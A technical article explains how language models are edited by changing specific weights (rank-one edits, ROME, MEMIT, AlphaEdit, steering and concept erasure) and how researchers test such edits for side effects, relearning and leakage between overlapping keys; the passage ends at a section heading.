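# Editing language models by decomposing the feature space of each layer

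## Layers, features and edits to weights

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers in its matrices. Model editing means changing something specific that a trained model does, such as which company it names as the maker of the Chrome browser, by altering some of its weights directly instead of retraining it. Because the model uses the same weights to process every other text, researchers try to split a layer's feature space into parts and confine the change to the part that carries the relevant fact, concept or behaviour.

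### One token through one layer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different weights. Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", adapted from an example in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), and follow the token "Jordan". The model first turns it into a vector h, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each layer then computes two more vectors of the same length and adds them on:

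h_new = h + a + m

The vector a comes from attention, which copies information over from earlier tokens. At "Jordan" it can bring in the fact that the previous token was "Michael". The vector m comes from the MLP, the layer's feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. In GPT-2 the MLP reads h after attention has added a to it, while in GPT-J, another commonly edited model, both blocks read the same h. Each block only adds to the vector, so after the last layer the vector equals the initial one plus all the a's and m's. This running total is called the residual stream. Meng and colleagues take this description from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

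A change to m in one layer is added directly to the stream, where every later layer can use it. It also changes the input to those layers, so their own contributions shift too. For this reason, MEMIT, the editing method in the paper by Meng and colleagues, recomputes the activations after each layer it edits.

### The MLP as a memory

Inside the MLP, a first matrix multiplies the normalised stream vector and produces a longer one, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A nonlinear function then sets negative entries to zero or close to it. Call the result k. Its entries are the activations of the layer's neurons. A second matrix W multiplies k and brings the length back down:

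m = Wk = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

Here w₁ to wₙ are the columns of W, and the second equality follows from the definition of matrix-vector multiplication. Each neuron corresponds to one column and adds it to the stream in proportion to its activation. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) notes that many recent models insert a gating step before W. This changes how k is computed but not the sum.

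In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted this sum as a lookup in a memory. In this view, each row of the first matrix is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the corresponding column of W is the value that the layer writes when the pattern appears. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training snippets that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as snippets ending in "substitutes" for a neuron in layer 1 and snippets about television shows for one in layer 16. The evidence for the values was weaker. In the upper layers, the token that a column favoured most matched the next token of the neuron's top snippet in up to 3.5% of cases,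 which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched.

A single neuron also rarely determines a layer's prediction. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. This is a problem for edits that try to change a fact by rewriting one column of weights.

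Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use the words differently, and much of the later work on fact editing has followed them. Their key is the whole vector k that enters W, and their value is the whole vector m that comes out. A matrix can store such pairs. Suppose the keys k_A, k_B and so on are perpendicular to each other and have length one. Then the matrix

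W = m_A k_Aᵀ + m_B k_Bᵀ + …

returns m_A exactly when k_A comes in, because every other term vanishes. Keys that overlap need a correction, and once there are more keys than dimensions a matrix can in general only fit the pairs approximately.

*Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives an example in which the key k stands for the subject "Chrome" and the value for "was developed by Google". The editor looks for a change ΔW such that (W + ΔW)k gives a new value that leads the model to "Apple". Meng and colleagues hypothesize that training makes W store what the model knows about a subject under that subject's key. They test this hypothesis by checking whether edits based on it work.

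### Features, and why they overlap

The vectors that can occur at one place in a layer, such as the keys that enter W or the residual stream after layer 10, belong to a vector space called the feature space of that place. A feature is a direction in this space that researchers take to represent one property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks store properties this way, so each vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present.

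Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) brought the hypothesis into wide use in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but they could not settle on a definition of "feature". They considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They leaned towards the last definition but advised against getting attached to it.

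*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form fails because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and several models place numbers along a spiral. The weak form has plenty of support, but whether a given feature is a direction varies from case to case. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, relations that appear often in text, such as a country and its capital, had linear representations, while rarer ones, such as a company and its CEO, did not.

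Whether a probe finds a direction for a property also depends on how the researcher defines the property. One group trained linear probes, which read off a property as an inner product with a fixed direction, on a model of the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black discs from white ones only 62% to 75% of the time, but "mine" from "yours" 99% of the time. A claim that a model "has a direction for X" therefore applies only to the model, layer, definition of X and dataset that were tested.

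A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The smallest useful example has three features in a plane (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). The features are represented by arrows of length one, f₁, f₂ and f₃, at 120° to each other, so the inner product of any two is −½. Reading a feature means taking the inner product of the current vector with that feature's arrow and treating negative results as zero.

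| Features present | Vector in the plane | Readings along f₁, f₂, f₃ | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the reading is perfect. With two, both come out at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this text from one that has none of the features. So superposition works as long as few features are present at once. The overlap also affects editing, because pushing the vector one unit along f₁ changes the raw readings of f₂ and f₃ by −½ each.

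Real layers are roomier than a plane. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out the price of reading them with plain inner products. If at most s features are present at once, the layer's width has to grow roughly with s², where a cleverer nonlinear decoder gets by with roughly s. (Both widths also grow with the logarithm of the total number of features.)

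More important for editing, they also show that the direction along which a layer stores a feature can differ from the direction along which a probe or a later layer reads it. Accurate reading requires each feature's storage direction to be nearly perpendicular to the reading directions of the others. Two features can therefore be cleanly separable even if their storage directions overlap heavily.

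Neurons can respond to several unrelated things even without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular features rotated 45° from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not overlap, and axes aligned with the features separate them completely.

### Changing a layer with a rank-one matrix

The simplest change to W is to add a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, a column u multiplied by a row vᵀ. When a key k comes in, this matrix puts out u(v·k). It measures how much of k lies along v, and writes that amount of u: read along v, write along u. For example, with u = (0, 3) and v = (1, 0):

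```
W = | 2  0 |     u vᵀ = | 0  0 |     W + u vᵀ = | 2  0 |
    | 0  1 |            | 3  0 |                | 3  1 |
```

The table shows what the layer does to three keys, p, q and r. Its last column shows the result of leaving W unchanged and adding u to every output.

| Key | Original output | With W + uvᵀ | With u added every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
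| q = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| r = (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.2, 2.6) | (1.2, 3.8) |

The rank-one change has its full effect on p and none on q, which is perpendicular to v. It has 60% of its effect on r, which overlaps with v by 0.6. Tilting v to (1, −0.75) would remove the effect on r and keep the full effect on p, but q would then move to (0, −1.25). In two dimensions, no read direction affects p without also affecting q or r. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so the editor has more directions to choose from.

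The same arithmetic shows how to store a new pair. Setting u = m* − Wk and choosing any v with v·k = 1 sends a key k to a chosen value m*. Many vectors v satisfy v·k = 1, and editing methods differ largely in which one they choose.

### Weight edits, steering and fine-tuning

The last column of the table covers steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes steering and weight changes with a single formula. A weight change shifts the layer's output by ΔW·k, which depends on the input, whereas steering shifts it by a fixed vector, just as a change to the layer's bias term would. The rank-one edit could leave the output for q unchanged because q has no component along v. Plain steering has no v, so it shifts the output for q too.

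Steering is easy to undo, since it ends when the operator stops adding the vector. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, list this as one of its main advantages over fine-tuning, which is hard to reverse. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who want to erase concepts from models, object that steering does not persist, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the vector. Editing the weights avoids this problem because the change is stored in the parameters.

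Fine-tuning and weight editing both change the weights permanently, but they produce the change, ΔW, differently. Fine-tuning runs gradient descent on training examples, over all the weights or a chosen subset, and uses whatever ΔW results. An editor picks the matrix and constructs ΔW to meet a stated aim, usually while trying to hold everything else fixed. The distinction is not sharp. LoRA, a popular lightweight form of fine-tuning, restricts ΔW to a product of two thin matrices. This product is a sum of a few rank-one matrices, the same form as many edits.

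*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an equivalence between changing a model's weights and changing its activations. It holds to first order, so it may break down when the changes are large. Choosing one kind of edit over another does not by itself avoid side effects. Xu and colleagues tested local weight changes, LoRA and steering on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. With all three, the harder they pushed the model towards a concept, the less coherent and on-task its text became.

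### From single facts to parts of a layer

Editing in the sense used here took shape in 2022, first with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng and colleagues used it to change single facts in GPT-2 XL by adding a rank-one matrix to the second MLP matrix of one middle layer. Later that year, MEMIT stored thousands of facts at once by spreading the change over several layers, the third to the eighth in GPT-J. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods have the same objective, to keep the outputs for old keys and produce new values for the edited ones. ROME must produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT only has to come close.

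Neither method rules out any directions in advance. Later ones, AlphaEdit among them, ask which part of the layer's space the change may use, and they divide that space in different ways:

- Subspace methods keep or discard whole groups of directions, chosen by how much the keys vary along them or by an optimiser that learns which ones matter for the new fact; Park and colleagues use the first criterion for keys and the second for values.
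- Sparse-feature methods train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and then, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do, change the weights that write the chosen features.
- Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices themselves into rank-one pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input, and Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each piece to a feature that it reads or writes.

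## Defining the change and the tests for side effects

A side effect is a change that the editor did not intend, so an editor can count side effects only after stating what the edit should change. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines locality as agreement between the edited and the original model on every input outside the scope of the edit. This is difficult to compute because there may be infinitely many such inputs, so tests can cover only a sample. Researchers have to choose that sample before the edit, because if they choose it after seeing the edited model, they can easily end up with one that makes the edit look better than it is. The choice of sample can also greatly change how methods compare. When Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, ranked ten editing methods by the usual locality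 scores on two standard datasets, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

### One changed fact, six kinds of prompt

Suppose a model answers "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" with "Illinois Institute of Technology", and an editor wants it to answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues use this example, which also includes a person called Mike who works at the Illinois institute. The table extends the example to the prompts an editor would want to test.

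| Kind of prompt | Example | Wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | Where does Watts Humphrey work? | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Paraphrase | Which institution employs Watts Humphrey? | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Inference | In which US state does Watts Humphrey work? | Massachusetts, no longer Illinois |
| Same person | In which year was Watts Humphrey born? | Same answer as before |
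| Similar person | Where does Mike work? | Same answer as before |
| Unrelated task | A school arithmetic problem | Same answer as before |

Some prompts fit neither half of the table. A person who changes employers may or may not move, so the editor has to decide in advance whether the answer to "Where does Watts Humphrey live?" should change, or leave the question out.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, state four scores for such prompts. Call the original model f⁰ and the model after t edits fᵗ. The set E holds the edited prompts x with their new answers y, N(E) holds paraphrases, D(E) holds questions whose answers follow from the new facts, and O(E) holds unrelated questions. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so each score is a share of prompts:

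```
Reliability    = average over E     of  1[ argmax fᵗ(y' | x) = y ]
Generalisation = average over N(E)  of  1[ argmax fᵗ(y' | x) = y ]
Portability    = average over D(E)  of  1[ argmax fᵗ(y' | x) = y ]
Locality       = average over O(E)  of  1[ fᵗ(y | x) = f⁰(y | x) ]
```

Here argmax returns the answer y' with the highest probability under the edited model. The first three scores compare that answer with a correct one. Locality compares it with the original model's answer, so if the original model had Mike's employer wrong, a perfectly local edit would keep the same wrong answer.

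### What the four scores detect and miss

Most published numbers come from two benchmarks, ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE is a question-answering dataset whose paraphrases are made by translating questions into another language and back. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, uses false facts as its edits because a model is unlikely to produce them beforehand. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the unedited GPT-J already scored 21.6% for reliability on ZsRE, but only 0.4% on CounterFact. To test locality, CounterFact uses neighbours like Mike, whose true answer matches the edited person's old answer.

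Reliability shows that the edit took hold, but a model can pass by memorising one string of words. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, reached 100% reliability with GPT-J on CounterFact, but its generalisation score was 2.6%, the same as before the edit. Paraphrases expose this failure but do not show whether the model can use the new fact. Chen and colleagues tested this with MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of reasoning from the edited fact. AlphaEdit got 96% of the edited prompts right but 24.6% of the multi-step questions, slightly less than the 26.4% GPT-J got without any edit. Low portability can also mean that the model is bad at multi-step questions in general, so it helps to ask similar questions about unedited facts.

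A high locality score means little without reliability, because an edit that does nothing has perfect locality. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found no noticeable correlation between locality and reliability across methods, and one fine-tuning method had high locality but low success.

Researchers also use "locality" for different measurements. The formula gives an unedited model a locality of 100%, which is what Chen and colleagues report. In the results of Ren and colleagues, an unedited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scores 15.5%, which suggests that they compared its answers with the dataset's reference answers instead. AlphaEdit's 13.5% after a single edit would be a large loss from 100% but is a modest one from 15.5%. Interpreting a locality score therefore requires the unedited model's score on the same test.

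### Probabilities, neighbouring topics and free text

An edit can make a model less sure of an answer without changing it. KL divergence picks this up by comparing the next-token probabilities of the original model, p₀, with those of the edited model, p₁:

D_KL = Σ p₀(token) · log( p₀(token) / p₁(token) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives "Illinois" 90% and "Massachusetts" 10% as the first word of Mike's employer, and the edited model gives them 60% and 40%. The top answer is the same, so the prompt counts as unharmed under the locality formula, but the KL divergence is 0.23. An editor can compute this at every token of ordinary text, such as encyclopaedia articles, without writing any questions. However, KL divergence does not measure whether a shift is harmful. It also covers only one token at a time, and small shifts can change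 the content of a long answer.

Erasing a whole concept, such as uranium or Harry Potter, is most likely to damage knowledge in the same field. To test erasure, Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked the model 50 open questions about the concept, had another model grade the answers, and divided the accuracy by the accuracy before the edit. They also asked questions from similar domains and ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. General exams like MMLU detect broad damage but miss damage close to the target. On Gemma-2-2B, a fine-tuning method called ELM kept 89% of the MMLU score but only 54% of the similar-domain score. (PISCES, their own method, did best on both.) *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports the same weakness in MMLU for fact edits. Most methods scored about the same as the unedited model on MMLU but differed on questions designed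 to test locality.

The format of the questions also matters. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tests erasure with both multiple-choice and open questions, and finds that PISCES's strength is clearest on the open ones. A model that can't write about uranium may still pick the right option from a list.

Short answers are also weak evidence of how an edited model writes longer text. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), some edited models repeat themselves, and some produce the edited target whenever the subject comes up. For example, the Humphrey model might name the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when asked about Humphrey's childhood. Gur-Arieh and colleagues check coherence with AlpacaEval, which grades a model's responses to general instructions. Few of those instructions would mention Humphrey, so an editor also needs samples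 of text about him. Coherence scores also miss falsehoods that the model writes fluently.

### Relearning

A model can stop answering questions about a concept while its weights still hold the knowledge. To test for this, an evaluator briefly fine-tunes the edited model on related text that leaves out the answers, then asks the questions again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a model trained to forget hazardous biology, whose accuracy had dropped from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples of material the model was supposed to keep raised its accuracy back to 62.4%. Five examples are unlikely to have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

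In other cases, the model may learn the answers from the fine-tuning itself. TOFU is a dataset about invented authors. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though it could not have known the answers. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. A relearning test therefore needs a comparison model that never learned the material, as in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). If both models improve equally, the improvement is not evidence of leftover knowledge.

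Varying how closely the fine-tuning text relates to the topic also helps. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark, includes loosely related text, text about popular car brands, and meaningless filler. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that fine-tuning on even unrelated data can undo an erasure in networks trained on logical formulas. This fine-tuning mostly moved the weights along the same line as the erasure had.

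If fine-tuning does not restore what was erased, that result holds only for the data the evaluator tried. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the data used for the erasure.

### Scores that give away the answer

Many evaluations of editing use teacher forcing, which gives the model the question together with the correct answer and checks whether it predicts each answer token from the tokens before it. A model that still names the Illinois Institute of Technology as Humphrey's employer gets "Massachusetts" wrong, but it is then given that word and easily continues with "Institute of Technology". If each word is one token, the model scores 75%.

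In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such practices inflate results. They assembled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary questions, and used six methods to correct the ones a model got wrong, one edit at a time. Under the usual evaluation, average reliability was about 96%. When Llama-2-7B-chat wrote its own answers and another model graded them, the average was 38.5%, with methods ranging from 1.2% to 61.1%.

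Their controlled tests on Llama-3-8B show that teacher forcing accounts for only part of the gap. Without it, ROME's score fell from 98.5% to 96.7%. Cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer, as the usual evaluation does, mattered far more. When the model could write until it stopped by itself, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some models gave the right name and then repeated it over and over. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one began correctly with "April 1st" but went on "ends at noon on April 2nd". So the 38.5% doesn't separate edits that failed from edits that succeeded but left the model unable to finish its answer properly, which is also a failure for the user but needs a different fix.

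### Are researchers measuring locality properly?

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested the locality scores themselves. MEMIT's objective includes a weight, λ, on preserving the outputs for old keys. Lowering λ should make an edit less local, so a good locality score should get worse as λ falls. They made 2,000 edits at once in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT2-XL and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with λ ranging from 150 to 1.5 million. These are some of the results for Llama on CounterFact:

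| λ | Exact reference answer | Old answer preferred to new | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

The first two scores barely change. The second is CounterFact's standard test, which checks whether the model still gives "Illinois Institute of Technology" a higher probability than "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" for Mike. An edit that made the model answer "Stanford" could still pass. At the usual setting, however, the model's most probable next token changed for nearly a quarter of the prompts.

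The locality test in ZsRE is worse. Llama's answers agreed with the reference on only about 33% of a sample of the locality questions, and even those answers almost never used the exact wording. Teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6% on the questions where they agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so this locality score hardly measures knowledge. The editing method PMET raised the score from 38.6% to 47.8% while changing the top token on 87% of the questions.

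The choice of measure also affects how methods compare. AlphaEdit (87.2%) and MEMIT (87.7%) score almost the same on the usual CounterFact test, but their KL divergences are 0.63 and 0.43. The paper proposes using KL divergence and the overlap between the most probable tokens before and after the edit. Its rankings of methods by these measures were similar on the two datasets, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.97. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) has since adopted both measures.

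The case against the old scores is weaker than the Llama results suggest. On Qwen, the standard CounterFact score fell from 85.8% to 68.5% as λ decreased, and it ranked the settings perfectly. The validation is also somewhat circular, since λ limits drift inside the model and the new measures record drift in its output. A correlation between the two does not show that users would notice the drift. Both measures use only the first token after the question, where a switch from "He" to "Watts" counts as a change.

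### Averages and narrow samples

A low average KL divergence can hide a large change on a few prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two possible answers each. One edit leaves 999 of them unchanged but lowers the probability of the right answer on the last from 99% to 1%. Its average divergence is 0.0045. Another edit lowers the probability of one answer from 50% to 45% on every prompt, and its average is 0.0050. The second edit scores slightly worse, although only the first has erased something the model knew. In the experiments of Liu, Xu and colleagues, the gentlest setting on ZsRE had an average divergence of only 0.046, but the top token changed for 17% of the questions.

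The tests are also limited because people write or select the prompts, and they can only test what they think of. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by adding random noise to the input vectors of a prompt's tokens. They added it to the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, which gave them 6,000 inputs near the edited facts without writing new prompts. They then scored how similar the final-token vectors of the original and edited models were, with 100 meaning that the two pointed in the same direction.

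After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's locality on CounterFact was seven points better than MEMIT's (77.2 against 70.1), but their similarity scores on the noisy inputs were about the same (83.3 and 83.7). On ZsRE, both scored slightly higher for locality than the unedited model. Drift on noisy inputs might never matter in use, since they correspond to no actual text, but similarity was even lower on 5,000 real prompts related to the edited facts (74.0 for AlphaEdit and 71.4 for MEMIT). It is unclear how much a similarity of 74 affects the answers.

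More specifically, tests for side effects can miss changes to other facts about the edited subject. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, built a benchmark called FINE-KED to detect these changes. For example, after an edit changes who leads a country, the benchmark tests whether the model still names the correct capital. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B.

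| Method | Neighbours on CounterFact | Other facts about the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 85.9% | 80.9% |
| ROME | 77.3% | 53.0% |
| MEMIT | 80.9% | 61.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.5% | 65.6% |

ROME lost about nine points on neighbours and 28 on other facts about the subject. This is unsurprising because ROME and MEMIT take their key from the last token of the subject's name, where a question about Humphrey's birth produces a very similar key to one about his job. Mike's key can be nearly perpendicular to both, so a rank-one edit to a fact about Humphrey can leave facts about Mike almost unchanged.

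*Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) describes a related test in which the evaluator puts the edited statement before an unrelated question. If the statement is "Watts Humphrey works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the model may give Humphrey's new answer to a question about Mike, even if the edit doesn't affect its answer when the question is asked alone.

### A minimal test set and a control

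For a single fact, a reasonable minimum, written down before the edit, would be:

- the edited prompt and several paraphrases, with the model writing freely until it stops;
- a few inferences from the new fact, and matching questions about facts that nobody has edited;
- other facts about the same subject and facts about similar subjects, scored separately, with and without the edited statement in front;
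- KL divergence on ordinary text, reporting the worst 1% of tokens as well as the average;
- samples of longer text about the subject and about other things, and one general exam.

Testing an erasure also requires questions from similar domains and a relearning test with a comparison model. The editor should run every test on the original model too. If the editor tunes the strength of the edit on some prompts, the final scores should come from different prompts.

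The editor can test whether the choice of directions helped by comparing the edit with a random one of the same size. Even a complete set of scores for the edit alone does not show this. If the edit adds uvᵀ to a matrix, the random edit adds u′v′ᵀ, where u′ and v′ point in random directions but have the same lengths as u and v. If the random edit does as much damage on unrelated prompts as the real one, the choice of directions did not reduce that damage.

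The comparison favours the control in one respect, because a random v′ in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given key, so the random edit may hardly affect the layer's output. A second control keeps v and randomises only u. It changes the layer's output on exactly the same texts as the real edit and adds a vector of the same length, so any difference in damage comes from the direction of that vector. Several random draws are better than one because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a shift of a given length is a much larger relative distortion along directions in which the activations normally vary little.

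## When an edit to one part of a layer leaves the rest alone

Unlike a random edit, a real one has to respond to its target, and the target's key overlaps with other keys. The size of this overlap determines how much of the change leaks to other inputs. Low leakage alone does not make an edit local, however. Four conditions have to hold:

1. The read direction picks out the target and little else.
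2. Later layers use the written direction only as the editor intends.
3. The model itself uses the feature that the edit changes.
4. No second mechanism in the model does the same job.

An edit changes behaviour outside its target if the read direction is too broad or if later layers use the written vector for other things. It is more likely to do too little if the model doesn't use the feature or has a second mechanism for the same behaviour. The editor may then strengthen the edit and cause side effects that way.

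### How much of an edit leaks

Let k be the target's key and δ the vector that the editor wants to add to the layer's output. The simplest edit is

ΔW = δkᵀ / (k·k)

For any input x, it changes the output by

ΔW x = δ (k·x) / (k·k)

When x = k, the fraction equals 1 and the output changes by δ. For any other input x of the same length as k, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between x and k, so the output changes by half of δ when that angle is 60°.

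In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is zero on average and typically about 1/√d in size. For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, so one edit shifts an unrelated input by less than 2% of δ. Now suppose an editor makes 1,000 edits with independent random keys, each with a δ of length one. The shifts partly cancel, so their squares add up, and the typical total is

√(1000 / 4096) ≈ 0.49

An input that nobody meant to touch has now moved about half as far as a single edit moves its own target.

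Real keys can be worse because they share components. If each of the 1,000 edited keys has a cosine of 0.05 with x, the total is about 1.6 when the δs point in unrelated directions and 50 when they all point the same way.

ROME lowers the leakage by reading along C⁻¹k instead of k. The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over a large sample of keys, and multiplying by C⁻¹ plays down the directions that many keys share. The fraction of δ that leaks to x becomes

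p(k, x) = (C⁻¹k)·x / (C⁻¹k)·k

For example, k = (3, 1) and x = (3, −1) share a large first component, so reading along k leaks 8/10 of the change to x. If the sample contains only these two keys, C is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, C⁻¹k is proportional to (1/3, 1), and reading along C⁻¹k leaks nothing to x. Adding a third key, (3, 0), to the sample makes the leakage −0.2 for x and 0.4 for the new key, because two dimensions cannot separate three keys.

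AlphaEdit restricts the edit more than ROME does, keeping it out of the directions that protected keys occupy. ROME's multiplication by C⁻¹ also strengthens the parts of k along which ordinary keys hardly vary, which becomes a problem when edits accumulate.

### How much real keys overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, computed p for every pair among 128 subjects from CounterFact, at every layer of eleven models. If a layer stored each subject separately, p would be zero for any two different subjects, but every layer of every model had pairs with nonzero p. Most values were close to zero, and a few pairs overlapped strongly. The overlap also depended on how they measured it. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, most pairs were close to perpendicular after the correction by C, while the raw keys showed no such tendency. An editor should therefore compute p for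 the read direction the method will use, since the plain cosine between keys can be misleading.

Within a model family, the overlap values tended to concentrate more sharply around zero as models grew, and more in early layers than in late ones. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker superposition. They measure it with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme compared with the rest. But the typical disturbance from an edit depends on the average squared overlap, so a layer with high kurtosis isn't necessarily safer to edit.

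A read direction fails to be selective for the extreme pairs. In the first layer of GPT-J and three GPT-2 models, p was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. When the editor changed Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model also gave French for Bukovsky. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had a p of 1.00 in GPT-J.

Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but for GPT-J there is a simpler explanation. Its first MLP reads each token's initial vector before attention has added anything, so the key depends on that token alone. Both operating systems end in "1", and both surnames end in "ovsky", which may well be a single token. If the keys come from the last token of each name, as in ROME, the two keys in each pair are identical, and no read direction can separate them. A later layer could separate them, because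 its vectors also contain information from earlier tokens.

The measured overlaps between shifts average about zero, which suggests that interference grows more like the square root of the number of edits, at least for typical pairs. The paper concludes instead that interference grows linearly and eventually ruins the model, but linear growth requires shifts that keep pointing the same way. Earlier edits are disturbed more than later ones, because each edit can only disturb those before it.

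### Intrinsic dimension and editability

ROME and MEMIT add δ in proportion to the overlap, so almost every input gets a little of it. An alternative is to add δ only when the overlap is nearly complete. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with a single neuron. It rewrites the neuron's row in the first MLP matrix so that the neuron responds only to inputs very close to the target, and the neuron's column in W so that the neuron outputs the correction.

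They then proved a limit on how often such a neuron responds to other text. It depends on the intrinsic dimension of the layer's features, which measures how well spread out they are. Let x and y be the feature vectors of two random prompts. The intrinsic dimension at a threshold τ is

n(τ) = −1 − log₂ P[ (x − y)·y ≥ τ ]

For vectors spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius one, n(0) equals d. If the neuron responds to inputs whose cosine with the target is at least 1 − θ, the theorem states that

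P(the edit responds to a random prompt) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2), with n taken at τ = 2θ(θ − 2)

The reasoning is easiest to see for vectors of length one. Sutton and colleagues used θ = 0.005 in their experiments, so the neuron responds to inputs within 5.7° of the target. Any two such inputs are at most 11.5° apart. If a random prompt triggers the edit with probability P, two independent prompts both trigger it with probability P², so P² is at most the probability that two random prompts are within 11.5° of each other. Taking the square root gives the theorem's bound on P. At most about 1 in 1,450 random prompts triggers the edit if the intrinsic dimension is 20, and at most about 1 in 1.5 million if it is 40.

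Sutton and colleagues used 20,000 Wikipedia prompts to estimate the intrinsic dimension in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B (which is not a transformer). It was typically much lower than the number of dimensions in the layer, and highest around the middle of the model. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompts in the test sets triggered the edits. The text still changed somewhat, in later layers mostly because the edit had overwritten a neuron.

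The theorem covers random prompts, so it guarantees little about the prompts closest to the target. Many paraphrases probably also fall outside the 5.7° range. Sutton and colleagues accept this because they want to correct the answer to one exact prompt, but changing a fact requires an edit that generalises. The theorem also doesn't apply to ROME and MEMIT, which have no threshold.

### What later layers do with the written vector

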